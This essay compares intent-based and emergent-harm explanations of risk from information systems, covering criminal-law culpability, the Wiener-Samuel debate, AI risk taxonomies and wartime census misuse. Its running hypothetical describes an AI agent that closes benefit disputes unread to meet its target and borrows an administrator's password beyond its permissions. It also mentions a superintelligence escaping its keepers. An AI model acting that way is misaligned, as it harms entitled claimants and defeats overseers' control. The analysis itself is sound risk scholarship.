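# Intended Misuse and Unintended Harm as Explanations of Risk from Information Systems

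## The two framings and where they came from

An information system is any arrangement of data, software, machines and procedures that stores, processes or acts on information. Examples include a records office with its clerks, a bank's payment network and an artificial intelligence (AI) system. When such a system harms people, explanations tend to trace the harm either to people who meant to do something harmful with the system or to system behaviour that nobody asked for. The choice of explanation affects where investigators look, whom they blame and what they recommend, and scholars have argued over it since at least 1960.

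Both explanations can apply to a government database of citizens. Suppose a state combines its tax, health, benefits and address records into one register, and a privacy advocate fears that the police will search it for people the government dislikes. Bostrom (2011) examined this fear in *Information Hazards*, arguing that the register may do exactly what its specification requires and, by doing so, make it easier for the state to watch its people and act against those it considers disloyal. He pointed out that trust in the present government does not fully answer the fear, because a later government inherits the register and a harsher one abroad may treat it as a precedent.

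A woman who lives on state benefits may instead fear harm that no one intends. The register may confuse her with a stranger who has the same name and birthday, stop her payments and send the notice to a flat she left years ago. Every official she calls then sees the same wrong entry and believes it.

The advocate uses the intent-based framing and looks for the danger in what the people who build, run, use or attack a system mean to do with it. The claimant uses the emergent-harm framing and looks for the danger in system behaviour that no person chose. Both framings can explain the same event. If criminals copy the register from a forgotten backup server, one investigator will ask who the criminals were and another will ask how a ministry forgot a server.

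### Whose intent, and what kind of accident

An analyst who studies intent has to specify whose intent they mean. An outside attacker, such as a thief who breaks into the register to steal identities, has no right to access the system. A user, such as a clerk who looks up where his former wife now lives, has a valid login but a private aim. An operator runs the system from day to day, and might be a contractor who sells extracts from the register to debt collectors. The owner, here the state, decides the register's purpose and can turn the whole register against a minority by lawful order. Any of these parties can commit misuse, which means the deliberate use of a working system for a harmful purpose.

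The distinction between the parties matters because a defence against one may do nothing against another. Strong passwords keep out the thief but not the clerk, who has authorised access. A log of searches may expose the clerk's misuse, but it may not stop a ministry that owns both the register and the log.

An owner's harmful intent may also arise only after the system goes into service. Bostrom asked his readers to imagine a twenty-first-century Stalin whose security service could search old emails and search-engine queries, including those his enemies wrote before he came to power, when they had no reason to be guarded. The engineers who built the archive had no such purpose, so even a thorough inquiry into their motives would have found nothing harmful.

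Emergent harm comes in two kinds. In interaction harm, parts that each work as designed cause harm together. For example, a tax office might record a change of surname at once, while the benefits office records it once a month and a payments program treats a claim as lapsed if the two surnames differ. A woman who changes her surname when she marries then loses her income if the payments program runs before the benefits office updates its record. An engineer who inspects the programs one at a time will find no fault, because each one meets its specification.

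In agent-driven harm, a program pursuing a goal takes harmful steps that nobody requested. The program may be an AI agent, which is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps, with little human approval of each step. Suppose the ministry sets an agent to clear a backlog of disputed records. Closing a dispute unread shortens the backlog just as resolving it does, so the agent starts closing disputes without reading them. When it lacks a permission it needs, it uses an administrator's password from an old file. No one asked for either step. Unlike the surname case, this one centres on a single program, and an investigator can read its actions in order and see how each served the goal.

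### Between purpose and accident

Criminal lawyers have long needed finer distinctions than intended and unintended. They call the mental state that an offence requires its mens rea. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute completed in 1962 as a model for US legislatures, has four grades of fault: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. These replace older words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, according to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*. The scheme spread widely. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) reviews the law of twenty-five states whose fault provisions show its influence.

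A person causes a result purposely when causing it is her conscious object, as when an intruder deletes a hospital's records so that its patients will suffer. A person acts knowingly when she is aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not she wants it. A benefits director acts knowingly if she switches off a slow identity check after reading a forecast that the change will cut off several hundred eligible people a month. Recklessness requires less certainty. A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. A project manager may be reckless if she reads in a test report that the software mixes up people with similar names and releases the software anyway to meet a deadline. A negligent person doesn't notice the risk, though she should have, and her failure to notice is a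 gross departure from reasonable care. An engineer who builds a national register without asking whether two citizens can share a name and a birthday may well be negligent.

The intruder belongs to the intent-based framing. The engineer is close to the emergent-harm framing, since she never thought of the harm. The director and the project manager fit neither. In the *Model Penal Code*, "intentionally" means only "purposely", so the director did not intend anyone to lose benefits, and an analyst looking for hostile purposes would overlook her. But she had the forecast when she chose the behaviour that hurt people, so she hardly fits a framing in which no person chose the harm. The project manager chose a risk without choosing the harm, and if the software happens to work, his decision may never be noticed.

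Where a law does not specify the required mental state, the Code by default accepts proof of purpose, knowledge or recklessness. This boundary, too, is not drawn at purpose, since it groups the director and the manager with the intruder and excludes only the engineer. When an offence requires knowledge of some fact, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, unless the person actually believes that the fact is false. A seller of phone-tracking software who thinks it very likely that a customer is stalking someone, and who asks no questions, therefore knows it under the Code.

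One person can also act with several grades of culpability at once, because the test applies to each element of an offence separately. A data thief may enter a hospital network purposely and crash its patient monitors recklessly. The thief's intent explains the break-in much better than it explains the crash.

All of this concerns the minds of persons, a word that in the Code covers human beings and, where relevant, corporations and associations. A program is not a person in this sense, so the agent that emptied the queue of disputes has no grade of fault, and a court would have to find fault in someone connected with it. While the Code was still in draft, people were already arguing publicly about whether a machine might do something that its makers had not, in any sense, put into it.

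### What comes out of a machine

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular, reassuring belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless people have put it in, so people can always step in and change its course.

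Wiener's main example was a program for playing checkers (draughts). A simple game program gives numerical weights to such things as the value of the pieces and their freedom to move, scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score. A learning program also reviews the record of past games, works out which weights would have matched the games it won rather than those it lost, and uses them in later games. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of play and training, such a program could beat the man who had written it. It remained clumsy in the endgame because it used one strategy throughout, which no longer suited a nearly empty board. He still thought that its maker did not have fully effective control of it, because he could not foresee its tactics or, in detail, the weights behind them.

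He added that a machine may work so fast that people who could in principle understand everything it does understand it only after the task is over. Even a working off switch does not solve this problem, because the person supervising the machine may lack the information he needs to know when to press it. Wiener compared him to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no feedback from them about where his limbs are.

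The last part of the argument was about the purposes given to machines. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If the rules of a war game differ from what the country wants, a machine that learns strategy from the game may win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival. So he wrote that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

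Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, answered in September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are either the programmer's, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by rules the programmer also supplied. In his view, anyone who disagreed had to believe in magic or hold that the human will is an illusion.

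The two men were discussing the same program and largely agreed about how it worked. Samuel asked where its purposes came from, and his answer is hard to fault for a machine of that kind, since he wrote both the scoring method and the procedure for revising the weights. Wiener asked whether people could foresee the results and stop them in time. A reader can accept Samuel's whole reply and still expect the bottle factory to go bankrupt, because the machine ruins the owner by faithfully carrying out his own purpose. Samuel conceded more than he seems to have noticed when he used the phrase "subsidiary intentions". A programmer can supply the rules for deriving intermediate goals without knowing which goals they will yield, and the ministry's agent with its borrowed password is an example.

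Samuel kept to his view. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field neither a myth nor a threat to man. Nearly twenty years later, Samuel (1981) drafted comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani on an older paper by Wiener. He wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that events had shown Wiener's fears to be largely unjustified. He thought Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for the failings of people. Computers had by then done a great deal of useful work, which gave his view some support. But by his own account that work was chiefly storing and processing information, and Wiener had seen the worst danger elsewhere.

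In an older paper, which Samuel dated to 1952, Wiener had held, as Samuel quoted him, that the dangers of the machine did not come from an independent will and were only "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". That is close to Samuel's own position, and Samuel remarked that the conclusion was still valid. By 1960 Wiener had a learning program to consider, but he still based his warnings on speed and badly stated purposes, neither of which requires a machine to have a will.

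### Big Brother and the indifferent office

Databases raised the same question about bureaucracies instead of machines. By the end of the twentieth century, American journalists, politicians and judges usually compared the danger of computer records to Big Brother, the all-seeing ruler in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In 1974, Justice William Douglas of the US Supreme Court wrote of "an Orwellian age" and listed the dossiers of credit bureaus, police forces, the CIA, the FBI, the tax service, the armed forces and the Census Bureau. When private firms began to collect as much as governments did, writers called them "Little Brothers".

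Solove (2001), in *Privacy and Power*, argued that Big Brother was the wrong metaphor for databases. Big Brother is an owner with a hostile purpose who harms people by finding out what they hide, causing inhibition, self-censorship, embarrassment and damaged reputations. According to Solove, American privacy law grew up around that picture of surveillance and disclosure, and so it dealt poorly with what databases did to people. He proposed replacing it with Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a court prosecutes a man without ever telling him the charge. The danger there is a thoughtless process of indifference and arbitrary error, in which people have no meaningful part in the collection or use of information about themselves. Databases make this worse because they change how public and private offices make decisions about people and widen an existing imbalance of power.

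A speech in Congress that he cites in a footnote illustrates the confusion. In a 1994 debate on credit reporting, a Representative Kennedy spoke of an "Orwellian nightmare" that had befallen tens or even hundreds of thousands of consumers. He was describing credit reports that contained errors and that companies passed around without the consumers' knowledge. The consumers had no way of finding out about the errors, but nobody was spying on them to break their will.

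Solove conceded that Big Brother describes some facets of the problem. His argument establishes that serious harm can occur without an oppressor, but not that oppressors are rare. Harm can also be intended without a single oppressor behind it. *We know everything about you*, the Christian Science Monitor's review of his later book *The Digital Person*, reports his view that no central power uses databases to oppress people, then lists companies eager for buyers, police looking for criminals and thieves after identities, all of whom have aims. Kafka's office, too, employs people who decided what to collect and whether anyone could correct it, and some of them would be in the same position as the benefits director, knowing what would follow and not much caring.

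### Malfunction, misuse and the clever program

Bostrom gave the two worries technical names. Most of his paper is about the dangers of true information that people spread, but its seventh section covers computers and networks. He left out physical damage, such as that from a dropped laptop, a flood or a sledgehammer attack, unless the damage then spreads by informational means.

He defines an "information infrastructure failure hazard" as the risk that a system will malfunction, by accident or through a cyber attack, and harm its owners, users, third parties or dependent systems. An "information infrastructure misuse hazard" is the risk that a system will serve a harmful purpose by working as specified. His main example of misuse is the citizen database.

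Bostrom distinguished the pair by whether the system works as specified, rather than by whether anyone intended harm. A hostile hacker and an honest programming error therefore both fall under failure, although only the first involves a culprit. A table that combines the question of specification with the question of intent has a gap.

| | Somebody means harm | Nobody means harm |
|---|---|---|
| The system departs from its specification | A hacker corrupts a bank's software (failure hazard) | A programming error corrupts a bank's software (failure hazard) |
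| The system works to specification | A government searches the citizen register for dissidents (misuse hazard) | The register passes a wrong entry to every office that asks (no separate name) |

Solove worried about the unnamed case, which also includes the mismatched surnames. Bostrom came close to covering it. He first described the misuse class broadly, as harm caused by systems that function as intended, but his formal definition requires a harmful purpose. Later classification schemes handle this difficulty by classifying intent separately.

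Bostrom set apart two further hazards in which the harm comes more directly from the system's "agency" (his quotation marks). A robot hazard comes from the system's physical capabilities, such as those of a driverless vehicle that can launch missiles on its own initiative. In an artificial intelligence hazard, the threat comes mainly from the program's cognitive sophistication, whatever equipment it controls at the start. Bostrom thought a program would have to be very advanced to pose a significant threat of this second kind. His example was a superintelligence that reasons better than any human and can exchange only text with its keepers, but talks or hacks its way out. The agent in the ministry needed only a goal, some tools and a stray password.

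His text and his summary table are inconsistent about where AI belongs. In the text, he declined to count robot and AI hazards as information system hazards, apart from special cases such as a virus that infects a robot's operating system. He reasoned that a human brain is also an information system in some sense, and that a category covering every risk from intelligence would be too mixed to be very informative. The table nonetheless lists the AI hazard under information systems, as does *Types of information hazards*, a later listing of his definitions.

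Bostrom's most ordinary example is also the hardest to classify. A badly designed email program makes it too easy for an unwary user to forward a reply to everyone in her contact list. Bostrom placed this on the border between failure and misuse because it is unclear whether the program is working to its specification, and because people could disagree about how to divide the blame between the designer and the user. The user sent the email, but she meant only to answer a friend. The designer may never have watched anyone use the program, or he may have read many complaints about the button and left it where it was. In the second case he is much more like the project manager with the test report, though the embarrassing email would be the same either way.

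## How risks are sorted by cause

Researchers who classify hundreds of risks cannot debate each one at length, so they need a procedure that other people can repeat. They ask a fixed set of questions about each scenario and label it according to the answers. The usual questions are who or what acted, whether anyone expected the outcome and whether the system met its specification. Schemes differ in which questions they include and whose expectations they count, so two careful analysts can classify the same event differently.

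A larger version of the ministry's backlog can serve as the test case. Suppose a company sells the dispute-clearing agent to every benefits office in a country. The offices tell it to shorten their queues, the agent closes disputes without reading them, and several hundred thousand people lose income they were entitled to.

### Entity, intent and timing

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain the AI Risk Repository, a public database of AI risks. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024) searched for documents that classify the risks of AI and copied out every risk those documents listed. By spring 2025 they had 1,612 risks from 65 documents.

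To label the causes, they started from a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which sorted dangerous AI systems by when they became dangerous and whether the danger came from outside or from the system itself. They tried his categories on a sample of risks, changed the categories when a risk did not fit, and repeated this until the scheme stopped changing. The final version has three questions, and each risk gets one answer to each.

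| Question | Answer | When it applies | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A decision or action by people causes the risk | 39% |
| | AI | A decision or action by an AI system causes the risk | 41% |
| | Other | Something else causes it, or the cause is ambiguous | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | 34% |
| | Unintentional | The risk is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% |
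| | Other | The source does not make the intent clear | 31% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk occurs before the AI goes into use | 13% |
| | Post-deployment | The risk occurs after training and deployment | 62% |
| | Other | The source gives no clear time | 25% |

Here, a harm counts as "intentional" if it was an expected result of what someone was doing, even if she was doing it for another reason. This is wider than the everyday meaning, since most people would say she intended the harm only if she wanted it. The benefits director who switched off the identity check would count as a human, intentional cause, although she did not act purposely under the *Model Penal Code*.

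It is less clear whose expectation counts. When the dispute-clearing agent closes a file unread, it shortens the queue as its goal requires, so in that sense the closure is an expected outcome, though the company that sold the agent may not have expected it. The coders did not have to settle this, because they followed the wording of each source and did not infer intent. The same behaviour could therefore have entered the database under different labels if one author had described it as "AI that cuts corners to reach its target" and another as "unforeseen errors in automated casework".

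The scheme has a separate question about intent, so it can classify the case that Bostrom's typology left unnamed, in which a register passes on a wrong entry. But it has no question about specification, so a coder could give that case the same labels as an ordinary programming error, even though an engineer would look for the two in different places.

Slattery and colleagues also cross-tabulated the answers. The most common combination was an intentional human cause after deployment, with 18% of risks, followed by an unintentional AI cause after deployment, with 15%. Across all three timings, intentional human causes account for roughly 23% of risks and unintentional AI causes for 21%. Unintentional human causes, such as carelessness or indifference, make up about 11%, and intentional AI causes at least 8% (the published table leaves out cells below 2%). Lists of AI risks thus tend to describe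 harm caused by humans as intended and harm caused by AI as unintended.

All of these figures count risks that authors chose to write about. They do not measure how often harm occurs or how severe it is, and the database does not record this information. Frameworks that list more risks also have more influence on the totals. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that nine frameworks added in April 2025 contributed about 600 entries, while another nine added in December contributed about 200. The labels also involve judgement. A single reviewer coded each risk, with discussion where needed, and nobody has yet formally tested whether outsiders would choose the same labels.

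The newest edition of *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar breakdown. It covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents and attributes 42% to AI, 38% to humans (37% in another passage) and 21% to other causes. Intentional and unintentional risks make up 35% each. The "other" category for entity now also includes risks that arise from people and AI together but from neither alone. Only 7% of frameworks mention risks from several AI systems interacting, though this figure doesn't measure how much harm those interactions cause.

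### A decision tree with six outcomes

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, sorted risks by who is accountable for them. *TASRA* (2023) covers only harm on the scale of a whole society and uses fault tree analysis, a method from safety engineering. The analysis starts with the outcome to avoid and branches on one condition after another until every possibility has a place. Each question in Critch and Russell's tree has a yes-or-no answer, so the tree covers every case. They warned that a classification can cover every case and still be uninformative, as it would be if it sorted disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month.

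An analyst using the tree to classify the benefits agent first asks whether a unified group, such as a company, is primarily accountable for the technology. If dozens of firms and offices had each built a piece, and the harm had come from how the pieces interacted, the answer would be no and the label would be "diffusion of responsibility". Critch and Russell's real example is the 2010 stock-market "flash crash", in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted. One company made the benefits agent, so the analyst next asks whether the company expected the agent to have a major impact on society. If the company had only put a research prototype online, and offices had started using it without being asked, the label would be "bigger than expected".

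But the company sold the agent nationwide, so it expected a major impact. The analyst now asks whether it also expected a substantial risk to society. If its tests showed only faster service, the label is "worse than expected". If a test report described the agent closing disputes without reading them, and the company sold it anyway, the analyst next asks whether the company intended the agent to harm anyone. It wanted sales and had no wish to hurt claimants, so the label is "willful indifference", which applies to creators who let widespread harm happen as a side effect of a main goal such as profit or influence.

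The last question, whether the creator acts for a state, applies only if the creator intends harm. The label is "criminal weaponization" if a criminal gang built the agent to extort money from claimants, and "state weaponization" if a government built it to cut off a disloyal region's income.

The agent behaves the same way in "worse than expected" and "willful indifference" cases. They differ in what the company knew, which can be hard to find out. Critch and Russell illustrate willful indifference with a fictional firm, X-corp, whose automated testing system learns to gain users by leading existing users to create problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company never finds it convenient to change a profitable strategy. One of these employees arranges an outside audit, and the auditors, who cannot understand the system, find no fault.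 An investigator with only that audit would probably classify the case as "worse than expected".

The tree also focuses more on creators than on users. Read literally, its questions provide no separate category for a fraudster who misuses an honest company's product. The examples under "bigger than expected" include the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype, so a deliberate crime could be classified under a heading that suggests a forecasting error.

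### Sorting by remedy

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) has a more practical aim. It plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It groups risks into four areas so that the risks in each call for similar countermeasures.

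Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user intentionally instructing the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. In a mistake, the system's outputs cause harm that the developer did not intend, and the system did not know they would. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Structural risk comes from incentives and competition among many actors, with no single culprit or fault. By Shah and colleagues' test, a harm is structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

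No one told the benefits agent to hurt claimants, so its case is not misuse. Whether it is misalignment or a mistake depends on what the agent "knew" about the developer's wishes. The DeepMind researchers use "knew" very broadly. They include cases where a model would apply a bias learned in training without deliberation, and cases where training has led a model to believe that its developer is wrong. On that reading, the agent's use of an administrator's old password looks like misalignment. Closing the disputes might be a mistake, if nothing in its training or instructions indicated that someone had to read them first. A single afternoon's work could then involve both misalignment and a mistake. The researchers call their areas "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", and for mixed cases they recommend combining the countermeasures from each area.

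The scheme does not cover harm that the developer intends. If a government builds its own agent to cut off a minority's benefits, and the agent obeys, the developer is also the user. The harm doesn't go against the developer's intent, so by these definitions it is neither misuse nor misalignment, even though it is exactly what the privacy advocate feared from the citizen register. The omission is understandable for a company deciding how to protect its own models, since its safeguards are hardly meant to restrain the company itself, but it makes the scheme a poor guide to misuse in general.

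How a risk is classified also determines who works on it. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their programme because they think ordinary engineering practice, such as testing, already makes severe harm from mistakes unlikely. They leave out structural risks because a developer can do little about them without new norms and institutions. If the benefits agent's behaviour counts as misalignment, it falls within a large research effort, whereas a mistake would be left to ordinary testing.

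Other bodies divide risks differently. The International AI Safety Report 2026, by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It counts both loss of control and ordinary unreliability as malfunctions, so an analyst who follows it need not decide what the agent knew. A framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which the MIT AI Risk Repository added in December 2025, has separate categories for misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic risk, so the analyst must again choose between loss of control and accident.

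### The case for a structural category

The political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had argued for a category of structural risk six years before the DeepMind paper, which Dafoe co-wrote. Most writers on AI policy then divided risks into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policy then aims at the same step, with ethical guidelines for engineers, limits on dangerous tools and punishment for offenders. The chain of causes is often much longer, and there may be better points at which to intervene.

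Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example was the European railway network before the First World War. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis of mostly defensive decisions into a general war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates a structural cause but doesn't prove that the railways were one.

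Zwetsloot and Dafoe then separated the effects of AI on its surroundings from the effects of those surroundings on AI. As an example of the first, better data processing might let one state track another's missiles and submarines closely enough to threaten its ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. Fearing that loss, even a government with defensive aims might escalate early in a crisis, and the resulting war need not involve autonomous weapons. They left open how plausible this was.

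Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate the opposite direction with a fatal crash. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a person, and commentators first blamed its vision system. They report that later investigations found the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. More engineers or better cameras might have helped, but the same pressures would have remained.

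The two authors drew a test from cases like these, which is whether a change in one agent's conduct would greatly reduce the danger. People who analyze risks as accidents or misuse assume that it would. In a structural case, the danger would stay about the same. The authors compared such a case to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off. They wanted historians and social scientists to join the engineers, and governments to work on shared norms, since no country could remove such a risk alone.

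Risk lists have given this idea little space. In the 2025 edition of the repository, Slattery and colleagues found competitive dynamics in 21% of documents but only about 1% of entries. The format of the lists may partly explain this gap, because "fraud" divides easily into a dozen sub-risks, while a race between companies tends to take up one line, however much harm the list's author expects from it.

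### Is a known side effect an accident?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe had only wanted to add a perspective, but the machine-learning researcher David Krueger wanted people to stop using "accident" and "misuse" without caveats when they discuss existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably final catastrophe. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he said he thought the large majority of that risk was structural, like climate change. He wrote that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. In his view, "misuse" suggests that someone intended the harm, while "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen it, and so excuses developers who should have known better and in some cases almost certainly did.

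Many of the replies were about the word "accident". Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the official inquiry into the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, thought the word "structural", rather than "accident", excused people from blame. He argued that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, but a problem "in the structure" sounds like nobody's fault. Krueger called this a good point, though he worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when developers' incentives push them towards less caution.

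The substantive dispute was about intention. Byrnes wanted a way to distinguish an AGI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on from one that does so because they wanted it to. In his experience, newcomers kept assuming he meant the deliberate kind. Krueger answered that "a known side-effect is not an accident". Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, defended the distinction as very natural, since the developers either intended the bad thing the AGI does or did not. He thought it also covered mixed cases. If a would-be dictator builds an AGI but cannot make it pursue his goals, Bensinger would class the result as an accident, because what the dictator wanted makes no difference if he cannot get it.

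Krueger then asked whether "intend" meant that the developers had to seek the outcome, or whether it was enough that the outcome was a known or predictable result of what they did. Bensinger did not reply to that question, and his distinction depends on the answer.

The company with the test report falls between the two meanings because it released the agent knowing that it would close disputes without reading them, but did not want claimants to suffer. The schemes classify this case as follows.

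| Scheme | Label for the company that foresaw the harm and shipped |
|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | Human and intentional, if the source describes the company's decision as the cause |
| Critch and Russell | Willful indifference |
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment or mistake if "intend" means "seek"; outside both if it includes what the developer foresaw |
| Bensinger's distinction | Unintended if "intend" means "seek"; intended if it includes what the developer foresaw |
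| Krueger | Neither accident nor misuse |

If "intend" means "seek", the answer to Bensinger's question is that the developers did not intend this result. But the company then shares a category with a competitor whose honest tests found nothing wrong. If foreseen results also count as intended, the developers did intend it, and the company shares a category with the extortion gang. Krueger is right that a two-way division loses something in either case, because it leaves out the moment when somebody had a report and could have stopped the release.

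Bensinger still has a point about the purpose of the division, because an engineer who must stop the agent from closing files unread faces the same defect whether or not the company knew of it. Elsewhere in the thread, Bensinger objected to renaming accidents "recklessness" because researchers who do not feel reckless will assume the warning is meant for others, and because the argument will shift from the properties of the AI to the psychology of its makers. That is good advice for finding the defect, but it is less useful to anyone who wants to know why the defect reached the public.

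Calling the case structural does not settle it either. If the company is the only seller, refusing to ship would have spared the claimants harm, so the case fails Shah and colleagues' test. If three rivals have the same agent ready, one refusal changes little and the case passes, even though the company's knowledge is the same. The Uber crash also fails the test, since one team could have prevented it by leaving the brake on. Yet the pressure on that team explains why the brake was off and why another team might make the same choice. It is therefore more useful to ask about structure in any case, including an accident or a crime, than to treat it as a separate category, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe likewise presented it as a perspective to add to the other two.

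Analysts can fix the problem of foreseen harm with a similarly small change, by recording separately whether the developer sought the harm and whether the developer foresaw it. The gang sought and foresaw the harm, the competitor with the clean tests did neither, and the company with the report foresaw the harm but did not seek it.

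## How deliberate use of a system produces harm

The extortion gang is the easiest of these culprits to explain, because its members wanted the harm they caused. An intent-based explanation of such a case follows a chain of five links: a motive for doing something that will hurt other people, access to a system that can help, the capability to use it for that purpose, the act itself and the resulting harm. Breaking any link prevents the harm. The clerk who wants to find his former wife fails if his login covers only another district, if the register holds no home addresses or if a supervisor stops him before he searches.

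An information system can alter every link in the chain from motive to harm. It seldom creates a motive, but an ambitious official who has a complete list of a minority's members may think of a use for it. The system widens access by bringing together records once kept in hundreds of separate offices. It adds capability because users can search by religion or birthplace in seconds, and software can do tasks they lack the skills to do themselves. Automation lets one person do what once took a large staff, and the harm can then reach everyone on file.

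The motive, access and skill needed to misuse a system need not all belong to one person. A politician may have the motive but need help from a registrar who has the access and a statistician who has the skill. Much of the history of misuse by states is about people who gave that help or refused it.

### Registers under new masters

Seltzer and Anderson (2001), in *The Dark Side of Numbers*, listed ten documented cases in which states used censuses or population registers in major human rights abuses, or in which statistical officials tried to extend such systems when abuse was highly likely. They sorted the data into three levels of detail. Macrodata are totals for a country, a province or a large city, and are of little use in planning an arrest. Mesodata are totals for areas so small, such as a village or a city block, that someone can use them to direct an operation on the ground. Microdata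 identify individuals by name, number or address.

Six of the ten cases are from the Holocaust. The Netherlands had completed a comprehensive population register before the German occupation. In 1938 H. W. Methorst, director of the Dutch statistical office, wrote that the register would follow each person "from cradle to grave" and make town administration and social research easier. By early 1941 J. L. Lentz, the head of the registration office, had adapted it into special registers of Jews and Roma. These registers and the matching identity cards played an important part in the arrests that preceded deportation to the death camps. According to Seltzer and Anderson, 73% of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40% of Jews in Belgium and 25% in France.

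Comparisons between countries cannot isolate the effect of a register, because the occupations differed in many other ways. A comparison within the Netherlands is more informative. Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews. The best explanation the two researchers could offer was that the refugees had avoided registration, but people who had already fled once may also have been quicker to hide.

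In Rwanda, governments with opposite aims used the same population register. During the 1930s, the Belgian colonial administration used it to assign people fixed identities as Hutu or Tutsi, which had been rather loose categories, and to favour the Tutsi. The Belgians kept the register when they switched their support to the Hutu in 1959, and Rwanda kept it after independence in 1962. Local offices were still sending the capital monthly counts and yearly lists of residents by ethnicity when the genocide began in April 1994, and its organisers used this information to plan and carry out killings. Seltzer and Anderson considered this use established, though they wrote that nobody had yet worked out the register's role in detail.

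The researchers also asked why statisticians had helped. In the twentieth-century cases, ideology, patriotism and fear seemed to matter less than bureaucratic opportunism and professional zeal. For example, the heads of the statistical agencies in occupied France and Norway proposed large new data collections on their own initiative. The sample is small, and the researchers cautioned that it may not be representative. Still, an investigator who looks only for hatred could miss statisticians who helped carry out a hateful policy for other reasons.

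### The American census in wartime

A foreign power took over the Dutch register, and successive governments inherited the Rwandan one. The US Census Bureau, however, stayed under the same government throughout the Second World War, and its director led the effort to change its rules. In *Discussion*, a 2006 reply to another account of the episode, Anderson and Seltzer traced that effort through government files.

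Under a 1929 law, the Census Bureau could use individual returns only for statistics, could show them only to its own sworn employees, and could not use them to the detriment of the people they described. The bureau repeatedly refused FBI requests for information about people under investigation. In late 1939, the Justice Department and the military intelligence agencies proposed a law to give themselves access. The bureau's director, Austin, opposed it, and its backers dropped it in early 1940, partly because they feared that fewer people would answer that year's census.

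Austin had to retire early in 1941. His successor, J. C. Capt, began working to open the returns within days of taking over. A bill passed the Senate that year but stalled in the House. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December, Capt proposed an executive order to bypass the ban. When that failed too, he arranged an amendment to a war powers bill, which became law in March 1942.

By then the bureau was already helping the army remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast. It published its first special tables on people of Japanese ancestry two days after Pearl Harbor. It later supplied counts for small districts and maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block, and it sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to help. Anderson and Seltzer quote a telegram in which Capt told Dedrick not to be "hampered by old Bureau habits, precedents, and practices"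 and reminded him that the bureau should receive official and public recognition for its work.

None of this required anyone's name, because an army can use a block map to find which streets to go to. A confidentiality rule written to protect individual returns may not cover such a map. When Seltzer and Anderson wrote in 2001, people generally agreed that the bureau had broken the spirit of the law, if not the letter.

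The bureau denied for decades that it had also released names. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reports that in 2007 the same two researchers found proof in the Commerce Department's files. On 4 August 1943 the Treasury Secretary, Henry Morgenthau, asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, and the bureau supplied them a week later. There were 76 people on the list, according to The New York Sun's *Census Bureau Aided Internment Of Japanese, Researchers Say*.

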